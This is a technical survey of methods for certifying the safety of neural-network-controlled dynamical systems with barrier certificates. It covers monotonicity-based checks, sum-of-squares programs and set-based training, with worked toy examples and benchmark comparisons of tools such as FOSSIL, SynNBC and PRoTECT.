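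Some systems have a structure that makes verification effort depend far less on the number of state variables. A system is monotone if raising some state variables or inputs never lowers any state variable at the next step. In a traffic network, for example, more cars on the roads now never means fewer cars on any road a moment later. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use this property in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*.

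The paper assumes that the unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that raising a variable of an unsafe state never makes the state safe. It proves that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate, so the search can be limited to monotone functions without excluding any safe system. The learner uses a network whose architecture makes it monotone for any weights.

Checking a monotone certificate is then a matter of evaluating corners. Divide the state space into boxes, and write p for the corner of a box where every variable is lowest and q for the corner where every variable is highest. For each box, the verifier checks that

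if B(p) ≤ 0, then B(F(q)) ≤ 0.

The check covers every state x in the box. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(p) ≤ 0 because p is no higher than x. The check then gives B(F(q)) ≤ 0, and F(x) is no higher than F(q), so B(F(x)) ≤ 0. The check requires only a simulator that returns the next state, not a formula for the dynamics.

The toy system with steps of 0.1 is monotone, and if only the states with x ≥ 1.2 are unsafe, the unsafe set is upper-closed. With B = x − 0.8, a single simulator call at x = 0.81 proves the condition for every state. The call returns 0.791, where B is negative, so by monotonicity no state at or below 0.81 can move to one where B is positive. Above 0.81, B is already positive and the condition doesn't apply.

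Alavi and colleagues compared their method, which uses monotonicity, with FOSSIL on models of interacting populations. FOSSIL took 47.5 seconds for two populations and did not finish within 12 hours for three. Their method took 5.2 seconds for two and 10.1 seconds for a hundred. In larger tests, it took nine minutes on a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and 13 minutes on a network of 13,659 oscillators modelled on a power grid. FOSSIL does not use monotonicity, so the difference in times reflects the benefit of knowing that structure more than the quality of the two programs.

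Verification takes few simulator calls. Every published count equals n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables and K is the number of consecutive steps that the certificate's conditions span (1 in the check above). The oscillator network needed 13,666 calls with K = 2. The traffic network needed 151,001, mostly because K was 50,000. A large K can make up for coarse boxes. With K = 1, a traffic model with only two state variables needed 103,000 boxes, so even a system with few state variables can take a lot of computation to verify. Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of calls grows in proportion to n, but their proof assumes that the number of boxes does not grow with n.

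The benchmark problems are also easier than their size suggests. Their initial sets are boxes, so one initial state has the highest value of every variable. In a monotone system, the trajectory from that state under the largest possible disturbance stays at least as high as every other trajectory in every variable. Simulating that one trajectory therefore bounds all the others for as long as the simulation runs, and the certificate extends the result to unlimited time.

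A policy trained with reinforcement learning will often break the system's monotonicity. A sensible controller pushes the deputy back harder the further it lies to one side of the chief, so a higher position leads to a lower velocity one step later. In the tests that involve a controller, Alavi and colleagues train a monotone controller together with the certificate. They note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone system, which would in principle extend the method to spacecraft docking, but all the systems in their experiments are already monotone.

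## Polynomial certificates from convex optimisation

An older approach finds B without training, by solving a single optimisation problem for both B and a proof that B is valid. A successful run therefore returns a certificate that, rounding errors aside, needs no separate check. The method requires B, the equations of the closed loop and the descriptions of the sets to be polynomials. A policy network usually isn't a polynomial, so it has to be replaced with one.

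### Proving that a polynomial is never negative

Deciding whether a polynomial in several variables is non-negative everywhere is NP-hard for degree four or higher. It is much easier to test whether the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, which would guarantee that it is non-negative.

The polynomial x⁴ − x² + 1 can be written as zᵀQz, where z is the vector of monomials (1, x, x²) and Q is the symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0, −t), (0, 2t − 1, 0) and (−t, 0, 1). This holds for every t, because the two −t entries contribute −2tx² and the middle entry contributes (2t − 1)x², which add up to −x². The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some t makes Q positive semidefinite, meaning that Q has no negative eigenvalue. Any t from 0.5 to 1 does so. For example, t = 1 gives (x² − 1)² + x², and t = 0.5 gives (x² − 0.5)² + 0.75.

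Finding t means solving a small semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which unknown matrices must be positive semidefinite and their entries must satisfy linear equations. The matrices that meet these constraints form a convex set, so a solver cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum.

Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. The standard example is Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. A non-negative polynomial can therefore fail the sum-of-squares test, but every polynomial that passes is non-negative.

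A barrier certificate needs inequalities that hold on particular sets, such as the initial states. If a set consists of the states where g(x) ≥ 0, it is enough to find sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with

p = σ₀ + σ₁g.

Every term on the right is non-negative wherever g is. In 1993 Putinar published a partial converse. If p is strictly positive on a bounded set, and the inequalities describing that set meet a mild condition, then such an identity exists, with one multiplier σ for each inequality. The theorem does not bound the degrees required, so in practice one fixes a limit and raises it if the search fails.

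### The three constraints

Suppose the initial set is g_I ≥ 0, the unsafe set is g_U ≥ 0 and the state set is g ≥ 0. The program looks for a polynomial B, sums of squares σ_I, σ_U and σ, and a polynomial κ of either sign, such that these three expressions are sums of squares:

- −B − σ_I g_I;
- B − ε − σ_U g_U;
- κB − LB − ε − σg.

Here ε is a small positive constant. The third expression gives the Lie derivative condition because κB vanishes where B = 0, leaving LB ≤ −ε. A box is defined by several inequalities, each with its own multiplier.

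For the toy system, g_I = 0.25 − x² and g_U = x² − 1.44. With B = x² − 0.64 and both multipliers equal to 1, the first two proofs take one line each:

−B = 0.39 + (0.25 − x²),

B = 0.80 + (x² − 1.44).

To find such identities by computer, one writes each sum of squares as zᵀQz, where Q is an unknown matrix, and equates the coefficients of each monomial on the two sides. If κ is fixed, these equations are linear in the unknowns, and the result is a semidefinite program.

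The matrices grow quickly with the number of variables and the degree. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the matrix has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. A polynomial of degree 4 needs a 15 × 15 matrix with four variables and a 91 × 91 matrix with twelve. If B has degree 4 and the closed loop is cubic, LB has degree 6. With twelve variables, it needs a 455 × 455 matrix with 103,740 distinct entries, before counting the multipliers. For a fixed degree, the size grows polynomially in n, far slower than the exponential growth of a grid, but the growth is still steep when the degree is high.

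### Where convexity is lost

If κ is also unknown, the term κB multiplies unknown coefficients by other unknown coefficients, and the permitted choices no longer form a convex set. For example, if the product of two unknowns must stay below 1, the pairs (4, 0.2) and (0.2, 4) are both permitted, but their midpoint, (2.1, 2.1), is not, because its product is 4.41. The problem becomes a bilinear matrix inequality. Zhao, Liu and colleagues point out in *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance* that such problems are NP-hard.

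The usual remedy is to choose κ beforehand. Setting κ = 0 and dropping ε gives the stricter condition of Prajna and Jadbabaie, LB ≤ 0 at every state. Other fixed choices also give convex problems, but each may exclude certificates that a different κ would allow. One can also alternate between solving for B with κ fixed and solving for κ with B fixed. Each step is convex, but the sequence may stall before it reaches a certificate.

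Convex methods can miss certificates that exist, even for small systems. The Darboux benchmark in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* has only two state variables and quadratic equations. Earlier researchers reported that convex methods failed on it with polynomials of degree 6, but the paper's learn-then-check loop found a certificate with powers no higher than three.

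A third option is to obtain B by other means, such as training. Once B is known, κB is linear in the coefficients of κ, so checking B is a convex problem. SynNBC, described below, takes this approach.

### Replacing the network by a polynomial

A ReLU or tanh policy makes LB non-polynomial, so none of this applies to it directly. The solution is to find a polynomial p and a proven bound e such that the policy's action differs from p(x) by at most e at every state in a bounded set. The closed loop then satisfies

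dx/dt = f(x, p(x) + w), with |w| ≤ e,

where w is the unknown approximation error. One treats w as a disturbance and requires the Lie derivative condition for every value it can take. A certificate for this enlarged system covers the real controller, because the real error is one of the permitted disturbances.

On |x| ≤ 1, the cubic p(x) = −2.1x + 1.2x³ stays within 0.1 of the toy policy. The error reaches 0.1 at the kinks, x = ±0.5, and at the ends. The enlarged closed loop is

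dx/dt = −1.1x + 1.2x³ + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

With B = x² − 0.64 and w = 0.1, the Lie derivative is 2.4x⁴ − 2.2x² + 0.2x, and one can check by expanding that

LB = (2.4x² − 0.164)B − 0.5(x − 0.2)² − 0.08496.

Where B = 0, the first term vanishes and the rest is negative, so LB is negative. The same argument works for w = −0.1, with (x + 0.2)² in place of (x − 0.2)². Because LB is linear in w, it is also negative for the values of w in between. The error bound holds for |x| ≤ 1, which includes the region |x| ≤ 0.8. Three polynomial identities therefore prove that the toy controller is safe.

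This proof needed a κ that varies with x. With κ = 0, no polynomial of any degree would have worked. When x is within about 0.09 of zero, the permitted error exceeds the pull of the controller, so the state may move in either direction. A polynomial that never increases in either direction must be constant on that interval, and therefore constant everywhere.

A non-zero constant κ also fails if the state set is |x| ≤ 1. The disturbed velocity can be zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, and where it is zero the constraint requires κB to be positive. But B is at most zero at x = 0 and must be positive at x = 1, so no constant κ satisfies the constraint at both points. On the smaller set |x| ≤ 0.9, κ = −0.1 works. The choice of κ and state set can therefore determine whether the convex search succeeds.

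### What a loose bound loses

With the cubic and its error of 0.1, the boundary must lie below about 0.908 instead of below 1.

With a cruder replacement, verification can fail even though the controller is safe. The best straight line on |x| ≤ 1 is −4x/3, with an error of one third. The highest velocity it permits at a positive x is x − 4x/3 + 1/3 = (1 − x)/3, which is positive for every x below 1. The disturbance can therefore push the state outwards across any boundary we might draw, so no certificate exists for the enlarged system on this set. Raising the degree of B can't help, but a better p, a smaller state set or different error bounds in different parts of the set can.

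A more accurate p usually has a higher degree, and accuracy improves slowly with degree when the function being approximated has kinks. In one variable, the best achievable error for such a function shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the degree. If B is quadratic and the machine's own equations are linear, raising the degree of p from 3 to 7 raises the degree of LB from 4 to 8. The matrix then grows from 15 × 15 to 70 × 70 with four state variables, and from 91 × 91 to 1,820 × 1,820 with twelve.

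The bound e also needs a proof. For the toy policy, one can compare the formulas for p and the policy on each linear piece. Alternatively, one can test 201 points spaced 0.01 apart. The difference between p and the policy never has a slope steeper than 1.5, so this test proves a bound of 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.005 = 0.1075, which is still small enough. In twelve dimensions, one would need bound propagation or a similar method instead.

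If the policy outputs several actions, each action has its own error. One can add these errors to the program as extra variables, which enlarges the matrices, or, when LB is linear in the errors, check every combination of their extreme values. The docking spacecraft has two thrusters, so it would need four combinations.

Sha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations*, replace the controller with a polynomial that has a bounded error. They use the approximated system to generate candidate certificates and SMT solvers to identify the genuine ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN Controlled Systems* similarly encloses a controller trained with reinforcement learning, a method it calls polynomial inclusion, and searches for the certificate with sum-of-squares methods. Its software, NBCRL, handled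 nonlinear systems with up to 12 state variables, though it may retrain the controller if it finds no certificate. The size of the proven error matters as much as the number of variables in judging such a result, because a larger error leaves less of the controller's safety margin for the rest of the proof.

Non-polynomial terms in the equations of motion, such as sin θ, also need polynomial approximations with error bounds. The vehicle model of Tuncali and colleagues, for example, would need one for its sine term and one for its tanh network.

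### When the identity is only nearly true

Semidefinite solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and stop when the equations hold to within a tolerance, so their output is not yet a proof. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* calls such numerical solutions unsound for this reason.

Published certificates often contain rounded coefficients. For example, Dai and colleagues list a multiplier with coefficients such as 85.8767 and 0.001271. An identity built from rounded decimals can hold only approximately, and simply discarding the small terms is unsafe because they may be either noise or part of the proof.

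Rounding the solver's output to exact rational numbers often repairs it. Suppose that for x⁴ − x² + 1 a solver returns t = 0.7 and a matrix with the diagonal 1.0000001, 0.4000002, 0.9999999. The corresponding polynomial has small errors in all three coefficients. Changing the diagonal to 1, 0.4 and 1 makes the identity exact. The corrected matrix has eigenvalues 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7, so it is still positive semidefinite, which can be confirmed in exact rational arithmetic. At t = 0.5 or t = 1, one eigenvalue is zero, and even a tiny adjustment could make it negative. It is therefore better to have the solver find a solution well inside the permitted set than one on its edge.

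Sometimes the leftover error needs no repair. In the identity for the toy controller, the constant 0.08496 is a margin, so the conclusion still holds if the error is provably smaller than that for all |x| ≤ 1. This argument fails on an unbounded set, because even an error of −10⁻⁷x⁴ exceeds any constant in magnitude once |x| is large enough.

The other repair is to keep B but discard the solver's proof, round B's coefficients to exact decimals, and check the three conditions with an SMT solver. This brings back some of the computation that the convex method was meant to avoid. Zhao and colleagues claim formal soundness for their sum-of-squares checks, but suggest using the proof assistant Coq to make them more accurate in future. Without such a step, the guarantee depends on the numerical solver.

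### PRoTECT

*PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) presents an open-source Python tool for the direct search. The user enters the equations of motion, boxes for the state set and the initial and unsafe states, and a maximum degree for B. The tool searches in parallel for polynomials of degree 2, 4, 6 and so on. For a system without randomness, it stops all the searches as soon as one succeeds.

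PRoTECT searches for a B that is at most γ on the initial states and at least some larger number on the unsafe ones. Subtracting γ from B gives a certificate in the convention used here. PRoTECT imposes the convex condition LB ≤ 0 throughout the state set, so κ = 0, and solves the resulting program with Mosek or CVXOPT. By default, the multipliers have the same degree as B.

The two levels can be close together. For a model of an electric motor, they were 1.19 and 1.20, which leaves a gap of 0.01 to absorb numerical error. That is probably ample for a good solver, but a user who needs a strict proof should check that the error is smaller than the gap.

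Wooding and colleagues tested seven deterministic systems with one to eight state variables, none with a neural controller. PRoTECT was faster than FOSSIL on systems with up to four variables and slower on those with six and eight. They attribute the slowdown to the growing number of multipliers. PRoTECT's functions for deterministic systems have no setting for a bounded disturbance, so a user can't simply enter a polynomial in place of a neural controller, along with the approximation error. Adding that setting would not be enough for the toy system, which also needs a non-zero κ.

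### SynNBC

*Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems*, by Zhao, Qi and colleagues, introduced SynNBC, a tool that combines training with a sum-of-squares check. The learner trains a network whose structure makes its output a polynomial in the state, so multiplying out the layers gives B explicitly. The verifier then fixes B and searches for κ and the other multipliers, which is the convex problem described above.

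If the check fails, the software uses polynomial optimisation again to search for the state that most violates a condition, then retrains with extra points around it, much as FOSSIL does. The search may find no violation, because the check can fail on a valid B if the degree of the multipliers is too low.

SynHbc, a successor for systems that switch between modes, learns κ together with B during training. The verifier solves for a new κ and does not have to use the learned one. Once B is fixed, the initial, unsafe and Lie derivative conditions share no unknowns, so the verifier checks each as a separate optimisation problem.

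One of its examples has three state variables. The initial states form a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and the unsafe states form a ball around (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The first quadratic candidate failed. Its worst violation was at the initial state (−0.628, −0.613, −0.480), where the candidate as printed has the value +1.70 in the sign convention used here. SynHbc sampled 100 more points from an ellipsoid fitted to the nearby violations and retrained. The second candidate passed, and its value at the same state is −2.33.

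Zhao and colleagues compared SynHbc with other tools on 36 benchmarks. Ten of them switch between modes, which SynNBC cannot handle. The counts below come from their published results on the other 26.

| Method | How it obtains B | Systems solved, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| SOSTOOLS and YALMIP | convex program with κ fixed | 15 |
| PENBMI | non-convex program with κ unknown | 11 |
| FOSSIL | training, then an SMT check | 16 |
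| SynNBC | training, then a sum-of-squares check | 13 |
| SynHbc | training, then a sum-of-squares check | 24 |

Of the two direct methods, PENBMI searches the larger set of certificates but solved fewer systems, presumably because its problem is much harder. SynNBC solved fewer systems than the convex programs and failed on some easy ones with two variables. However, it found certificates for large systems, with 17 and 19 state variables, on which both direct methods failed.

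SynHbc's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they limited the direct methods to certificates of degree 6 and the competing learning-based methods to networks with one hidden layer. PENBMI solved both systems that SynHbc failed to solve.

The equations in all these benchmarks are polynomials, so the results don't show what is lost by replacing a trained policy. *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) extends the combination of training and sum-of-squares checks to systems with neural controllers.

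## Training in which zero loss is the proof, compared with learn-then-check

Ordinary training cannot prove a certificate because its loss covers only the sampled states. A loss that covered every state would prove the certificate when it reached zero. Kranzlmüller and colleagues published such a loss in May 2026. They replace samples with sets of states, and values of B with guaranteed bounds over those sets. Koller, Ladner and Althoff had already trained networks on sets in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) to protect them from adversarial attacks, in which a small change to a network's input greatly changes its output.

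This method is direct, like the convex programs of the previous section, because a successful run needs no separate check. But it fits a neural network by gradient descent, so it is not restricted to polynomials.

### Passing a set through a network

The method represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of the points

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁, …, g_q are called generators. In one dimension this is an interval, and in two dimensions it is a polygon symmetric about its centre. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly, by multiplying the centre and the generators by the weight matrix. For a nonlinear layer, the method replaces each activation function with a straight line plus a bounded error, and adds a generator for the error.

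Take B = x² − 1.21, the invalid candidate from the toy system, on the interval from 0.9 to 1.2. Here x = 1.05 + 0.15β, and squaring gives 1.1025 + 0.315β + 0.0225β². The term β² lies between 0 and 1, so one can write it as 0.5 + 0.5γ, with a new variable γ between −1 and 1. Then

B = −0.09625 + 0.315β + 0.01125γ.

Treating γ as independent of β makes the enclosure slightly too large, but it never leaves out a value that B can take.

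The formulas for x and B share the same β, which helps locate the zero-level set. If B = 0, β must lie between about 0.27 and 0.34, whatever γ is, so x must lie between 1.090 and 1.102. This one calculation shrinks the interval for x from length 0.3 to 0.012. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) introduced the technique for general network verification. Its title refers to zonotopes, which are projections, or shadows, of a higher-dimensional cube whose coordinates are the β's. The input and output are shadows of the same cube, so a constraint on one also restricts the other.

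The software encloses the whole zero-level set by cutting the state set into pieces and shrinking each piece in this way, repeatedly if necessary. It starts over at every training step because the zero-level set moves whenever the weights change.

### Three terms and the proof

The software then computes an upper bound on the Lie derivative over each piece. It bounds the gradient of B by working backwards through the network, multiplying by the transposed weight matrix at each linear layer and by bounds on the slope of the activation function at each nonlinear layer. It bounds the velocity over the same piece with interval arithmetic, then combines the two sets of bounds to bound the dot product of the gradient and the velocity, which is the Lie derivative.

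Let a be the guaranteed lower bound on B over the unsafe set, b the upper bound on B over the initial set, and dᵢ the upper bound on LB over the i-th piece of the zero-level enclosure. The loss is the sum of

- L_U = max(0, ε − a);
- L_I = max(0, b);
- L_D = Σ max(0, dᵢ + ε), over all pieces.

If the loss is zero, all three barrier conditions hold. None of the terms can be negative, so a total of zero means that each term is zero. Then a ≥ ε, and because ε is positive, B is positive on every unsafe state. Also, b ≤ 0, so B is at most zero on every initial state. Finally, any state with B = 0 lies in one of the pieces, where LB ≤ −ε < 0.

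With thirteen samples, the candidate x² − 1.21 had zero loss because no sample lay near 1.1. Here the Lie derivative has an upper bound of about 0.22 on the piece [1.090, 1.102], so the candidate is penalized. The valid candidate x² − 0.64 is not, because shrinking the interval [0.6, 0.9] leaves the piece [0.786, 0.802], where the Lie derivative is at most −0.31. Training also can't avoid the third condition by keeping the samples away from the boundary, as it did with the sampled loss. A continuous B that is at most zero on initial states and positive on unsafe ones must be zero somewhere between them, and the enclosure contains every state where B is zero.

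However, a positive loss does not prove that a candidate is invalid. The certificate x² − 0.999 is valid, but shrinking the interval [0.9, 1.2] leaves a piece that reaches 1.001, just past the point where the velocity becomes positive. Smaller pieces would correct the bound, but the true Lie derivative on the boundary is only about −0.001, so with ε = 0.01 the loss would remain positive however small the pieces were.

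### The cost of a step and the number of steps

Kranzlmüller and colleagues prove that one training step takes time of order

λ(m²qκ + τ),

where λ is the number of pieces, m is the width of the widest layer (counting the state variables as a layer), q is the number of generators, κ is the number of layers, and τ is the time needed to bound the velocity once. They call this quadratic in the width. But their own limit on q is the number of state variables plus the number of neurons, so q can grow with the width too, and the cost of a network with a fixed number of layers can then grow with its cube.

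They also describe the method as having polynomial complexity. That is true of a step with a given number of pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Cutting each axis into eight parts gives 4,096 pieces with four variables and nearly 17 million with eight. In their tests on systems with six to nine variables, Kranzlmüller and colleagues cut only two of the axes.

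The number of training steps has no corresponding bound. The loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent can settle where the loss is positive. Zero loss may also be unreachable with the chosen network and pieces, even when the system is safe, because the bounds are too loose for every certificate the network can represent. To give training a reasonable start, B was first fitted for ten steps to a smooth function centred on the initial set. After that, the average number of steps ranged from 16 on one benchmark to 3,187 on another.

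### Four tools on thirteen systems

Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their method with three other tools. FOSSIL trains a candidate and checks it with an SMT solver, SynNBC checks a trained polynomial with sum-of-squares methods, and PRoTECT finds a polynomial directly by convex optimisation. They ran each tool ten times on each of thirteen systems. The table shows mean times in seconds, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. A dash means that the tool solved none of the ten runs, usually because it does not accept that kind of problem. "Affine" means that the set-based method used B = w·x + b, with no hidden layer.

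| System | State variables | Form of B | Set-based | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | affine | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |
| Two Barriers | 2 | network | 0.6 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Peruffo | 4 | affine | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| Peruffo | 6 | affine | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Peruffo | 8 | affine | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 25.6 | 67.8 |
| Darboux | 2 | network | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | – | – |
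| Polynomial | 2 | network | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | network | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| Exponential | 2 | network | 19.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 3 | affine | 0.5 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 5 | affine | 0.5 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 7 | affine | 0.6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 9 | affine | 1.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

The set-based method is the only one that succeeded in every run. It was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the thirteen systems, so the paper's description of FOSSIL as "consistently slower" overstates the result. On the Exponential system FOSSIL was almost 200 times faster. On Darboux the set-based method was faster by half a second, which is much less than the standard deviation between runs (3.4 seconds for the set-based method and 5.2 for FOSSIL).

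The number of rounds in FOSSIL's loop explains part of the pattern. FOSSIL averaged 17 rounds of training and checking on the eight-variable Peruffo system and 11 on the six-variable one. Merging training and checking should help in such cases, and it did. But on seven of the thirteen systems FOSSIL averaged at most 1.3 rounds, so there was little repetition to eliminate. These seven include the four Ratschan systems, where the times differ by half a second or less.

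Several of the dashes are due more to the tools' input formats than to their methods. A parabola bounds the unsafe set of the Darboux system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues enclose this set in a zonotope, and say that SynNBC and PRoTECT failed because they use boxes, which fit the parabola too loosely. A sum-of-squares program could use the parabola's inequality directly. They also state that neither tool can handle the two benchmarks with multiple sets, but in their table PRoTECT solves one of them, Three Sets, in 0.2 seconds. That system has one initial box and two unsafe ones, and Wooding and colleagues designed PRoTECT to accept any number of unsafe regions. Two Barriers, which PRoTECT did not solve, has two initial boxes.

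Times for the same family of problems also differ between papers. For the eight-variable system, Wooding and colleagues measured 172 seconds for PRoTECT and 21.3 for FOSSIL, while Kranzlmüller and colleagues measured 67.8 and 47.7. For the six-variable system, FOSSIL was faster than PRoTECT in the earlier comparison (11.6 seconds to 17.0) but slower in the later one (12.2 to 7.7). The computers, set shapes and settings were not all the same, so a twofold or threefold difference in such a table may have little to do with the method.

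### How much depends on the settings

Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose the settings separately for each system, using one, three or five layers, learning rates that varied by a factor of 100, and 2 to 32 splits. The reported times exclude the time spent finding these settings. Repeating a run with ten random seeds measures how much the result depends on chance, but all ten runs benefit from the same tuning.

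They also tested three networks and four ways of enclosing the zero-level set on three of the systems, with ten runs for each of the 36 combinations. The first network is affine, the second has a hidden layer with eight neurons, and the third is deeper, with five neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Refinements, splits | Peruffo, 4 variables | Lyapunov | Exponential |
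|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8 | 100 / 40 / 40 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 2, 4 | 100 / 60 / 30 | 60 / 80 / 70 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 2, 8 | 100 / 90 / 30 | 50 / 100 / 80 | 0 / 60 / 90 |
| 4, 2 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 50 / 100 / 40 | 0 / 60 / 40 |

Overall, 172 of the 360 runs succeeded. Every run in the main comparison succeeded, but here only six of the 36 combinations succeeded every time, and ten never did.

The most surprising results are in the Peruffo column, where an affine B succeeds every time but a larger network reduces the success rate to as little as 30%. A larger network also raises the mean time of a successful run from about a second to between 47 and 440 seconds. It should have no trouble approximating an affine function, so the likely explanation is that the bounds loosen with every nonlinear layer, and training must find weights that both make B a certificate and keep the bounds tight.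 On the Exponential system, by contrast, no affine B passed within the limit of 10,000 steps. A user who doesn't know what shape the certificate needs may therefore have to try several networks, and each failed attempt runs for all 10,000 steps.

### Why the high-dimensional systems are easy

In the comparison, every system with more than three state variables has an affine certificate. An affine certificate has a constant gradient and a hyperplane as its zero-level set, so both can be bounded without approximating activation functions. Seven of the set-based method's nine wins over FOSSIL came on systems with affine certificates. The other two came from the five systems whose certificates had a hidden layer.

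One can even write down a certificate for the eight-variable system by hand. The benchmark comes from *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*. The rate of change of each of the first seven variables is the next variable, and

dx₈/dt = −576x₁ − 2400x₂ − 4180x₃ − 3980x₄ − 2273x₅ − 800x₆ − 170x₇ − 20x₈.

Consider the weighted sum

s = 576x₁ + 1824x₂ + 2356x₃ + 1624x₄ + 649x₅ + 151x₆ + 19x₇ + x₈.

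Substituting the equations of motion gives ds/dt = −s, so s decays towards zero and never changes sign. (The weights in s come from dividing the system's characteristic polynomial, (r + 1)²(r + 2)²(r + 3)²(r + 4)², by r + 1.) In the version that Kranzlmüller and colleagues use, all variables start between 0.9 and 1.1, where s is at least 6,480. In the unsafe box, they all lie between −2.2 and −1.8, where s is at most −12,960. The function B = −s − 1 therefore satisfies the first two conditions by a wide margin, and its Lie derivative is −1 where B = 0.

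In this benchmark, the state set is the box where no variable exceeds 2.2 in absolute value, but x₈ initially falls at a rate of at least 12,900 and leaves the box in less than 0.0003 time units. A tool that checks the conditions only inside the box proves safety only until a trajectory leaves, because the theorem covers trajectories that remain in the state set. The handmade certificate covers all time because its conditions hold everywhere. In the Ratschan systems, the first variable grows at a rate of about 1 and the box is 0.6 wide, so those trajectories also leave almost at once.

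All four tools ran on the same benchmarks, so none of this is a defect of set-based training. But the results are weak evidence about systems where the boundary must curve around many states in six or eight dimensions and the proof must hold over a long time.

### Adding a trained controller

The appendix to the paper by Kranzlmüller and colleagues lists the equations of all thirteen systems, which contain polynomials, sines and exponentials but no trained neural controller. In principle, the method can handle a fixed policy. It needs guaranteed bounds on the closed-loop velocity over each piece, but it does not need to differentiate the policy with respect to the state, so the policy can have kinks.

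Keeping the bounds tight is difficult. In their experiments, Kranzlmüller and colleagues bound the velocity with interval arithmetic, which gave very loose bounds for the toy policy earlier. On the short piece from 0.786 to 0.802, the policy outputs exactly −1, while interval arithmetic gives a range from −1.032 to −0.968. The upper bound on the Lie derivative of x² − 0.64 there is then about −0.26 instead of −0.31, which is still negative, so the proof holds. With a boundary closer to 1, the same error would make the proof fail.

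Larger policies make the problem worse. If each neuron receives 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, interval arithmetic can multiply the width of the bounds by ten at every layer. Three such layers could turn an uncertainty of 0.01 in the state into one of 10 in the action, even if the true action hardly changes. The software would then have to cut the zero-level set into far smaller pieces along many axes.

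Passing the zonotope through the policy as well would give a tighter enclosure. On the toy piece, both neurons stay active, the two generators cancel, and the result is exactly −1. If a neuron might switch on or off within a piece, the zonotope gains an error term but still records how the other neurons vary together. Kranzlmüller and colleagues mention this kind of enclosure as an option. Their software is built on CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that already propagates sets through neural controllers. CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* gives the example of a network that drives a car while keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

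The policy enters the formula for computation through τ, and the software has to repeat that computation for every piece at every step. With a thousand pieces and a thousand steps, training would need a million passes through the policy. Each pass takes little computation for a network with a few hundred neurons, so the looseness of the bounds is likely to be the greater obstacle. Loose bounds would act on the loss like a disturbance and may leave no certificate that the method can accept.

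### Which systems each method can accept

FOSSIL and the set-based method accept sines and exponentials, while the sum-of-squares tools need polynomials. All of them need the equations of motion, as do most methods for neural certificates, according to Alavi and colleagues.

Learn-then-check methods cover more kinds of properties. Edwards and colleagues extended FOSSIL to seven, including several that combine reaching a goal with avoiding unsafe states. For each property, they supplied a new loss and a new formula for the solver but left the loop unchanged. Abate remarks that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive but works surprisingly well on many different problems. The set-based loss of Kranzlmüller and colleagues covers only the three conditions of a barrier certificate. Other certificates would need their own bounds, which the same method could probably supply.

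### What the user has to trust

A proof by FOSSIL depends on the correctness of the SMT solver, the translation of the network into a formula, and the symbolic equations. Errors in the learner don't invalidate the proof, because the solver checks the learner's output. In set-based training, errors in the optimiser don't invalidate the proof either, because the loss is recomputed for the weights it produces. But the code that computes the bounds must be correct, including the code that encloses the zero-level set. If the enclosure missed part of that set, the loss could reach zero for an invalid certificate.

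The constant ε absorbs small rounding errors in the bounds for the unsafe set and the Lie derivative, but the term for the initial set has no such margin. If rounding makes a bound slightly too low, L_I could be zero even though B is barely positive at some initial state. Rounding every bound outwards or adding a margin to this term would prevent this.

Numerical error is a more serious problem for sum-of-squares methods. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* tested this on eight benchmarks. SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares package, returned candidates for five, taking 8 to 26 seconds. The SMT solver Z3 then proved one candidate valid, refuted another, and timed out on the other three after a minute each. The candidates had long decimal coefficients of very different sizes, which slow SMT solvers down even after rounding. So a method that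 is direct in principle can still need a check that is harder than the search.

The two approaches can be combined by passing a network that reaches zero set-based loss to an independent verifier. For an affine B with simple dynamics, the second check would take little time, and the proof would no longer depend on the bounding code. With a large network or policy, it might not finish.

### What a failed run means

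When set-based training ends with a positive loss, the pieces that contribute to the loss show where the bounds failed, but the candidate may still be valid there. The user can't tell whether to split the pieces more finely, change the network, train for longer or distrust the controller.

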